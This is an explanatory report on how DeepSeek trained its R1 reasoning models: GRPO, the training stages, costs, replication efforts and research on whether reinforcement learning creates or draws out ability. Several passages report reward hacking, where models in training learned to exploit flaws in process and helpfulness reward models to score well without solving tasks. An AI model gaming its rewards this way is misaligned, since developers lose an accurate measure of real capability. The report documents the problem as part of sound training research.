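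People often compared o1 with AlphaGo at the time. Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* introduced o1 as a merger of language models with "AlphaGo-style deep reinforcement learning". OpenAI's post may also have encouraged the comparison by reporting that o1 scored 74% on AIME with a single answer per problem and 93% when a trained scoring function picked the best of 1,000 answers. But this selection was an extra step applied to the finished model.

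DeepSeek tried process reward models and tree search, and gave up on both. For process reward models, its researchers found it hard to define what counts as a step and to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels were unreliable, and human labels were too slow to produce in quantity. The model in training also learned to exploit flaws in the reward model. Tree search was difficult because a text can continue in far more ways than a board game can. When DeepSeek capped the number of branches, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek says its failures don't prove that these methods can't work.

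The day after R1's release, Nathan Lambert noted in the newsletter article *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (Interconnects, 2025) that attempts to replicate o1 had been moving strongly away from explicit search. He concluded that new technical recipes normally don't protect a company for long.

Someone inside OpenAI could have saved DeepSeek the time it spent on these two methods. DeepSeek has not disclosed how long that was, but its researchers explored both and still released R1 within 130 days. A stolen hint about the reward would have saved DeepSeek only part of those 130 days. The hint could have been more useful to teams that kept building on search.

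### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

In the central experiment, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to its pretrained model, V3-Base, without first showing it any worked solutions. DeepSeek gave the model a short instruction to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. DeepSeek then ran the cycle of attempts, automatic checks and adjustments described earlier, with the model producing 16 answers to each question. The reward gave equal weight to correctness and the required format.

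DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for checkable tasks because the model being trained can learn to score well without solving the task. It saw this with a reward model for helpfulness, whose scores kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell.

The algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the same size to predict how much reward an answer will earn, and compares the actual reward with that prediction. GRPO uses the average reward of the group instead, which saves the memory and computing power for the second network. It adjusts the weights to increase this quantity:

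J = average over the group of min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A] − βD

A is the advantage, the answer's reward measured against the group's average. The ratio ρ is the probability of the answer under the current weights, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so while training on one group, making a good answer more probable than that limit does not raise the objective further. D measures how far the model has moved from a saved reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving. DeepSeek set β at 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

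Take a group in which 4 of the 16 answers are right. As in the earlier example, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. When the model has just written them, every ratio is 1, and the advantages average out to zero. Now suppose an adjustment makes each right answer 50% more probable and each wrong one 10% less probable. Ignoring the penalty:

- each right answer contributes 1.5 × 1.73 = 2.60
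- each wrong answer contributes 0.9 × −0.58 = −0.52
- the average is (4 × 2.60 − 12 × 0.52) / 16 = 0.26

The average has risen from 0 to 0.26, so the algorithm pushes the model towards the adjustment. With ε at 0.2, a right answer would count for at most 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, and the average would be only 0.13. DeepSeek set ε to 10, a much looser limit, in R1's first reinforcement learning stage. Its researchers found that a tight limit discarded too much of the learning signal and that too loose a limit could make training unstable.

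Each training step generated 512 answers to 32 questions, so R1-Zero's 10,400 steps used about 5.3 million answers. For comparison, Lambert wrote that his team normally ran hundreds of steps for its Tülu 3 models.

During training, the share of AIME problems that R1-Zero solved rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Part of the improvement came suddenly at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

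GRPO was not essential. In a test on a smaller model, DeepSeek found that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. Lambert thought that the rewards and the data were the key to this kind of training, and that many of the smaller details were interchangeable.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but it mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought and was poor at ordinary writing tasks. DeepSeek used it to produce training material, then started again from V3-Base with the four-stage process described earlier. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the paper published in Nature, reports tests of the model after each stage. The tests included AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to general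 requests over those of a reference model.

| Model | Training just completed | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning directly on V3-Base | 77.9 | 1,444 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable solutions | 59.0 | 1,534 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | First reinforcement learning stage | 74.0 | 1,687 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1,746 | 62.1 |
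| R1 | Second reinforcement learning stage | 79.8 | 2,029 | 87.6 |

For the first stage, DeepSeek kept only R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, another model rewrote more the same way, and people checked the results. Training on this small set of examples made the model easier to use but worse at mathematics.

Reinforcement learning then restored most of the lost ability. DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. The reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred to read the results.

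For the third stage, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the roughly 800,000 examples, instead of continuing to train the improved model that had generated most of them. The fine-tuned model scored 78.1% on AIME before any further reinforcement learning. Epoch AI saw this result as a likely reason for OpenAI to hide o1's chains of thought, since a modest number of them can turn a base model into a competent reasoner.

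The last stage ran for 1,700 steps and mixed checkable tasks with general requests. DeepSeek used rewards based on human preference only in the final 400 steps, because longer training on them made the model more likely to exploit the reward model. The stage mostly improved general helpfulness, but the model's Codeforces rating also rose by almost 300 points.

### How close R1 came to o1

DeepSeek could not easily access o1 from mainland China, so its comparison uses the scores OpenAI officially reported for the model's 17 December version.

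| Test | What it covers | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing in several languages | 61.7% | 53.3% |
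| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| MMLU | General academic knowledge | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 47.0% | 30.1% |
| DROP | Reasoning over a text | 90.2% | 92.2% |

Epoch AI compared o1 with DeepSeek's R1 on 11 measures and counted o1 ahead on six. Two of those six are the rating and the percentile from the same Codeforces test, so if Codeforces is counted once, each model leads on five tests. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, where DeepSeek had concentrated its reinforcement learning. The gap was widest on obscure facts, which a model mostly learns in pretraining.

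Companies tend to publish results that make their own models look good, and old contest problems may be in the training data. DeepSeek therefore also tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's release. R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. Epoch AI still expected o1 to be somewhat better overall. Lambert would have chosen OpenAI's model but thought R1 was "in the ballpark".

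DeepSeek was still behind OpenAI after matching o1. In December 2024, a month before R1's release, OpenAI had announced o3, a stronger reasoning model that it had not yet released to the public.

### What the reasoning training cost

DeepSeek gave no cost for this training in January 2025. Epoch AI estimated it at about $1 million. The actual figures came out with the Nature version in September, and DeepSeek priced each hour on an H800 chip at $2:

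| Work | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total for the reasoning training | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| V3, the model beneath it | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The V3 figures come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The total, including V3, was about $5.9 million. A rival that already had a comparable base model could repeat the final reasoning runs for about a twentieth of that.

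The runs were also short. R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 chips and R1 took about 80 hours on the same number, less than 12 days in total. Training therefore accounts for little of the 130 days between o1-preview and R1. DeepSeek needed the rest for research, data, failed attempts and the base model, and it had begun some of this work before September.

Both totals leave out most of that other work. V3's excludes earlier research, and R1's excludes the abandoned work on search and process rewards, as well as the preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a 30-billion-parameter model with older chips. Neither includes salaries or the cost of buying the chips.

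*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of openly documented models, gives an idea of what such experiments require. Its developers say that reinforcement learning has less developed theory than pretraining, so they have to find good settings for each base model by trial. Before fine-tuning their 32-billion-parameter model, they tried four learning rates, the setting that controls how strongly each batch changes the weights. Each trial used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, so choosing this one setting took about 37,000 GPU-hours. That is a quarter of the total that DeepSeek reported for R1, a much larger model.

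At least one other company reported a similar cost for its final run. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax trained its M1 model with reinforcement learning for three weeks on 512 H800 chips, for $530,000. M1 has 456 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion. The M1 run used about 75% more GPU-hours than R1's reasoning training but less than a tenth of what V3 required.

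### What happened when others repeated the recipe

DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its method, but it did not release its training code or complete data. Within days, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started the Open-R1 project to rebuild the missing parts. The project's first large product was a dataset of 220,000 mathematics problems with R1's solutions. Training models on this dataset showed that R1's answers are useful, but it didn't test whether outsiders could repeat the reinforcement learning.

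Other teams ran that test on Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba. DeepSeek had used it for a smaller version of the R1-Zero experiment, so the teams had a score to aim for. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2025) reached a similar score using the older PPO algorithm and about a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2025) scored slightly higher using a modified form of GRPO and half of DeepSeek's steps. DeepScaleR started instead from a very small model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers.

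| Experiment | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own trial | Qwen2.5-32B | More than 10,000 steps | 47 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | About a tenth of DeepSeek's steps | 48 |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | About half of DeepSeek's steps | 50 |
| DeepScaleR | A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers | 3,800 GPU-hours, about $4,500 | 43 |

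These teams reproduced DeepSeek's smaller experiment, and none of them came near R1's 80%. The DAPO team's first attempt, with plain GRPO, reached only 30%. The researchers suspected that DeepSeek had left important details out of its paper, and they needed several changes to reach 50%. One was to discard questions that the model always or never answered correctly, since those contribute nothing to learning. Another was to loosen the upper limit on how much more probable a good answer could become, so that the model kept trying varied solutions. The team published its code and data, so other teams no longer had to find these details themselves. DAPO appeared in March 2025, two months after R1.

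Many smaller claims from the same months did not hold up. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested published models under the same conditions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points. Changing only the random seed, which determines the words a model chooses, often moved scores by 5 to 15 points. Differences in software, hardware and the wording of the instructions moved them further. Under standard conditions, most of the reinforcement learning methods they tested gave small improvements, well below the published claims, and many of those improvements could have been due to chance. Fine-tuning on worked solutions produced more dependable gains.

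AIME is too short a test for the ranking of the three Qwen2.5-32B experiments to mean much, or for R1's 0.6-point lead over o1 to show which was better. But random variation can't explain R1-Zero's rise from 16% to 78%, which DeepSeek measured with 64 attempts at each problem. The retests weaken the claim that anyone could improve a reasoning model for a few thousand dollars, but they don't undermine DeepSeek's main result.

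### Whether rivals matched later reasoning milestones as fast

OpenAI previewed o3, its next major reasoning model, on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. DeepSeek published an updated R1 on 28 May, 159 days after the preview and 42 days after the release. As with o1, the lag looks shorter when measured from the public release than from the first demonstration. The updated R1 scored 87.5% on AIME 2025, compared with 88.9% for o3, and 81% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 83% for o3.

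In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. This was a harder test for labs trying to catch up because it requires complete proofs. DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training because it had no reliable way to check them.

DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 on 27 November, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement, which is almost exactly the gap between o1-preview and R1. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model also solved five of the six problems. DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs and used its grades as the reward for another that wrote them. This extended DeepSeek's method to work that a simple program can't mark.

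The two results are not strictly equal. Google DeepMind's model worked within the contest's time limit, and the official coordinators graded its proofs. DeepSeek reported its result months later, when the problems and solutions were public. OpenAI also used an experimental model that it did not plan to release for months, so it is unknown when it first had the ability. With those reservations, DeepSeek matched the score about as fast as it had matched o1. It used a base model from the V3 family and did not first have to pretrain a much larger one.

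## How much of the reasoning was already in the base model

DeepSeek started from its own capable base model when it matched o1 and, later, the Olympiad result. Whether a rival without one could move as fast depends on whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or mostly draws out those that pretraining already produced.

The way reasoning training works gives some reason to expect that it mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. The model learns from its own attempts, and under GRPO it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, the chance that a group of 16 includes at least one success is 1 − 0.98^16, or about 28%, so the model soon starts to learn from the problem. At a success rate of 0.01%, only about one group in 600 includes a success, and most of the computing power spent on the problem is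 wasted.

### How to count what a model can solve

Researchers test for hidden ability by giving a model many tries. The measure they use, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, then 1 − p is the chance that it fails, (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k fail, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, is 2%. The chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.98^256, or about 0.6%, so the chance that at least one succeeds, its pass@256, is about 99%.

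Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each of them 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is about 99%. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen to 45%, which makes it far more useful, but its pass@256 has fallen to 50% because it can no longer solve the second problem.

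### When base models overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, it compared each base model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. It made similar comparisons for programming and for problems with pictures, but those starting models had already had some post-training.

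With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. When the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models matched the trained ones and usually surpassed them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts per problem.

In one experiment, researchers tracked Qwen2.5-7B through 450 steps of GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of Olympiad-level math. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on the easier MATH-500.

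| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 (%) | Omni-MATH, pass@256 (%) | MATH-500, pass@1 (%) | MATH-500, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training nearly tripled accuracy on Omni-MATH but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by five points. On MATH-500, the differences at 256 attempts were about a point, and the trained model was briefly ahead. Three of the six training algorithms tested finished slightly above the base model on the Omni-MATH test. The evidence that training shrinks the set of problems a model can solve is therefore weaker than the evidence that it adds little to it.

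The results for individual problems show the same pattern. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model could solve 23, and its trained version could solve 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's count, because an AIME answer is a whole number, so the researchers read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. For five of the six problems they could judge, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. Lucky guesses are much less likely in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests, and the curves crossed there too.

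Yue and colleagues attribute this to the enormous number of texts a model could write. Pretraining makes sensible ones more likely, which is why the model earns any reward at all. But an attempt very different from its usual output will usually be nonsense and earn nothing, so the model keeps using approaches it already had. The researchers got a different result with a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. It scored higher than its base model at every k, presumably because the answers contained reasoning that the smaller model would not have produced without them.

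These experiments should be interpreted cautiously for two reasons. First, a customer with a hard problem seldom has an answer key to pick the one correct solution out of 256, so raising the success rate from 10% to 28% makes the model more useful. Second, the experiments were small compared with R1-Zero, which had 10,400 steps of training on a model many times larger. Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would eventually take a model beyond what its base can do.

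### The same training on different base models

A more direct test is to give different base models the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained both models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 identical training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

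The researchers attribute the difference to behaviors Qwen already showed before any reinforcement learning. It tended to check its results, abandon failing approaches, set intermediate goals and work backwards from the target, while Llama rarely did. Yue and colleagues cite several other studies, including one by Liu and colleagues, that also trace the self-correction seen in models like R1 to their base models. When R1-Zero began writing "wait" and "mistake" more often during training, it was probably relying more on a behavior it had already learned from text.

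Llama's handicap was easy to fix. Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned it on Countdown solutions in which another company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, displayed these habits. Llama then learned as well as Qwen, even when every example reached a wrong answer. Filler text of the same length had no such effect, so the benefit came from the habits and not from writing more. Llama also caught up with Qwen when the researchers continued its pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text, rewritten to bring out the same habits. Developers pretrain on trillions of tokens, so a follower whose base model lacks only these habits can add them with very little extra training.

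But Countdown requires hardly any knowledge, which is partly why the researchers chose it. In harder subjects, a base model may have gaps that training on a few million tokens can't fill. DeepSeek's trials suggest this, since R1-Zero scored far higher on AIME 2024 than a version of the experiment that used a much smaller base model, Qwen2.5-32B.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so most of the improvement must have come from something the model already had. The researchers later reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that a meaningless prompt raised the score by 19.4% without any training.

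*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, adds that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test, and that Llama and OLMo 2 (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) improved little or got worse. It lists three competing explanations:

- The clipping rule in GRPO favours habits that are already strong, such as Qwen's tendency to reason in the style of computer code. Shao and colleagues hold this view.
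- Qwen has seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B in only 3.8%. On a clean test, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- The effect depends on how strong a model is, not on its family. Supporters of this view calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter and report gains in models other than Qwen.

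*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the third explanation, or at least shows that the effect isn't peculiar to Qwen. An OLMo 2 model was trained on strings of random tokens, preceded by an instruction to solve the maths problem, with rewards decided by coin toss. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the result was very different. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Contamination can hardly explain a gain from training on random tokens, though it may well explain part of Qwen's score on MATH-500.

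These results also limit what we can conclude from the attempts to repeat DeepSeek's recipe. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO both used Qwen models, which have responded best to this kind of training. A rival with a different base model might have got much less from the recipe.

### Problems that models solve only after training

Others argue that reinforcement learning does create ability and that pass@k hides it. In the 2025 ProRL experiment, which continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, the trained model reportedly solved tasks that the base model had never solved. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why such gains may not show up in the averages.

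Their argument starts from the formula for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Developers often let a model try each training problem only 8 times per round. If one of the 8 attempts succeeds, the best estimate of p is 1/8, and pass@256 is then 1 − (7/8)^256, which is 1 to fourteen decimal places. More practice on that problem can't raise the score, but it can make the model use its most common approach more often and lose some rare successes on other problems. Since most of the training goes to problems with at least one success, pass@256 will tend to fall whether or not the model is also learning something new.

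Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems for 20 rounds. Between the fifth round and the last, its pass@1 on two hard tests went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%. Much of the narrowing thus came from training that was no longer useful and that a developer could have skipped.

Early in ordinary training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in 8 attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This is evidence against the idea that the base model sets a fixed limit.

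This does not settle the matter, because 256 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the base model may have been able to solve some of the "new" problems very rarely. If so, the dispute is partly about words, since raising a success rate from one in a thousand to one in two could be called either drawing out an ability or creating it.

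*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) shows how training can bring a task within a model's reach by making it more reliable at steps it could already do, without teaching it any new kind of step. In a task with many steps, the chances of getting each step right multiply. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete 20 steps in a row about once in 27,000 attempts, so even 256 tries would nearly always fail. If training raises the rate per step to 95%, the model will complete all 20 about 36% of the time. This effect matters most in long tasks, but most of the tests in this dispute consist of short mathematics problems.

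Other work from 2026 mostly supports the view that training draws out existing ability:

- *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) locates the losses in problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Its remedy preserves those solutions but, by its own account, does not find any that the base model lacked.
- *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) looked inside models doing arithmetic and concluded that training changed which answers they gave, and left their internal representations of reasoning errors much as they were.
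- *LUMOS* (2026) comes down in between. Its results suggest that reinforcement learning builds real reasoning ability in smaller models, but that at 32 billion parameters it mainly helps the model find correct answers in fewer attempts.

If LUMOS is right about size, frontier models should depend more on their pretraining than the small models in most of these experiments. That is an extrapolation, and R1's base model is about 20 times larger than the largest model in any of them. The unresolved part of the dispute matters less to a rival than two points on which the evidence agrees: training works best where the base model already succeeds occasionally, and the gains differ widely between base models. DeepSeek's 130 days are therefore a fair guide only for a company that already has a base model like V3.

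### How little information a pass-or-fail reward carries

A separate argument for the importance of the base model comes from counting information. A reward that can only be pass or fail carries at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. It carries less when the result is predictable. If the chance of success is p, the average information in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

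This comes to 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.81 bits at 25% and 0.14 bits at 2%. A group of 16 attempts with a 25% success rate therefore yields about 13 bits. The attempts may run to thousands of words, but the model wrote them, and only the reward shows which are right.

R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million attempts, and the rewards for correct answers carried at most one bit per attempt, or about two-thirds of a megabyte in total. In pretraining, a token carries more information the less the model expected it, and it carries one bit if the model gave it a 50% chance. If tokens averaged only one bit each, a trillion of them would carry 125 gigabytes, nearly 200,000 times as much as R1-Zero's rewards. DeepSeek trained V3 on several trillion tokens.

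If reinforcement learning teaches so little, a very small change to the model should be enough to store what it teaches. Engineers can test this with an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that they train while leaving the original weights unchanged. The usual kind, called LoRA, replaces a layer's weights W with W + AB, where A and B are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. Even the smallest LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million numbers.

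In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an adapter with only 13 adjustable numbers, which take up 26 bytes. It raised the already instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The adapter takes the main directions in which each layer already transforms its input and mixes them in fixed random ways. The trained numbers set the strength of each mixture, and many layers can share them. Fine-tuning the same 13 numbers on worked solutions reached only 83%. The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning forces a model to absorb every detail of an example, relevant or not, whereas a reward singles out the relevant ones.

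The 15-point gain is the most flattering of their results. In a second set-up, the untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and 13 numbers took it to 91.8%. The averages over six mathematics tests in that set-up are more informative:

| Numbers trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
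| About 100,000 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

Training just 196 parameters gave the instruction-tuned model 87% of the gain from full training. The mathematics model got only 29% from the same number, and even 100,000 parameters fell a fifth short of the full gain. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar but less extreme result in four pairs of models, where an adapter with less than 0.5% of the base model's parameters reproduced the accuracy of full reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH-500.

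Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge needed for these problems is already in the weights and that training only has to change the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer. They caution that they tested only mathematics. The results fit the view that most of the reasoning ability comes from the base model, since 26 bytes are useless without the billions of weights they adjust.

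Neither the adapters nor the bit count shows that reinforcement learning can't create ability. The count limits the amount of information in the rewards, but not its usefulness. Most of what a model absorbs from a trillion tokens has no bearing on solving equations, and a few bits indicating which of its approaches work may be more useful than gigabytes of text. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's later Go program, started with no human games, and its only outside feedback was who had won each game it played against itself. It still surpassed human players. Go is a much narrower domain than language, which is why the program could begin from random moves and a language model can't. But its success shows that a one-bit reward, repeated often enough, can teach a great deal. The count also leaves out the work needed to produce each bit, because someone has to write the task and build a check that the model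 can't cheat.

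## Whether reasoning training stays cheap as it grows

DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1 cost about a twentieth as much as the base model. Amodei said in January 2025 that this was because companies had not yet begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning. Developers have since published enough figures to show that this spending has risen steeply, but not exactly how much.

### From a twentieth of pretraining towards parity

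The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training for V3, about 0.2% of what pretraining took. A month later, R1's reasoning training used about thirty times as many GPU-hours as V3's post-training.

OpenAI and xAI have reported multiples rather than totals for the growth of their reinforcement learning compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI for a more than tenfold increase between o1 and o3, and xAI for a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. We can't tell from a multiple how large the stage has become, and a tenfold increase adds much less to total compute when the stage is small. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 5 for reasoning training. Raising the 5 to 50 lifts the total from 105 to 150, or by 43%. The next tenfold increase, from 50 to 500,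 quadruples the total.

OpenAI's jump seems to have come while reasoning training was still cheap. In June 2025, two months after o3's release, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining. DeepSeek also kept up. Its updated R1 came close to o3 on mathematics and science tests 159 days after OpenAI previewed o3. In January 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reported that the laboratories were concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning and that their main recent gains had come from it.

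DeepSeek's own spending rose too. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If pretraining cost about as much as V3's, that means more than 270,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice R1's total. DeepSeek also thought the gap between open and closed models was widening on complex tasks, and named too little computing power in post-training as one of three causes. It had a reason to stress this problem, because it was introducing its own remedy. Even so, a leading follower was saying that the reasoning stage had become expensive enough to hold followers back.

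Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, may already have used more compute on reinforcement learning than it took to pretrain the base model. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, reports that Cursor did this for its Composer 1.5 model, and that it scaled up reinforcement learning 20 times without changing the pretrained base. If both second-hand claims are right, reinforcement learning compute was at least 5% of pretraining compute before the increase, close to R1's share, and passed 100% in a single generation.

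The broadest claim comes from an October 2026 Economist article, reprinted by the Hindustan Times, which says that American firms now devote more than half of their computing resources to techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. It names no source for either figure. "Computing resources" might mean only final training runs, or might also include experiments and the chips that serve customers. The 2024 figure also predates o1, so it probably covers mostly preference tuning and unreleased research. Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, told Kantrowitz (2026) of the newsletter Big Technology that more than half of its training work involves reinforcement learning. But that figure describes Scale AI's own orders, which may not track how its customers use their chips. A share above half is plausible for some American firms,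 but only the direction of the trend is well supported.

### Why practice gets more expensive

In pretraining, the text already exists, so a model can process thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write each attempt one token at a time before anyone can grade it, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that developers use 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of operations takes twice as many GPU-hours in reinforcement learning.

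Longer tasks mean more waiting. R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps took 198 hours, or just over a minute each. If every step had to wait for a model to finish a five-hour programming job, the same number of steps would take almost six years. Developers avoid most of this delay with asynchronous training, in which some chips keep generating attempts while others update the weights. *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu AI's paper on its model of the same name, describes asynchronous methods for learning from long interactions.

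But asynchronous training creates a new difficulty, because the model has changed slightly by the time it learns from an attempt. DeepSeek found that failed attempts could destabilise training if the model had changed too much since writing them, so it left out the most outdated ones when training V3.2.

A long attempt usually yields no more feedback than a short one. A mathematics solution of 10,000 tokens and a programming session of 500,000 tokens may each be graded only pass or fail, so the session uses 50 times as many tokens to produce at most one bit of feedback. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on sequences of up to a million tokens. A group of 16 attempts of that length at one task would use 16 million tokens, and if all of them failed, the model would learn nothing from them.

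For agent tasks, the model also needs a computer to work on. DeepSeek built a system that runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, each an isolated environment where a model can run commands and edit files without affecting anything else. The system records every command and its result, so that an interrupted task can continue without repeating them. DeepSeek also saves each token of an unfinished attempt. Restarting interrupted attempts from scratch would favour short answers, which are more likely to finish before the next interruption, and would teach the model to write less.

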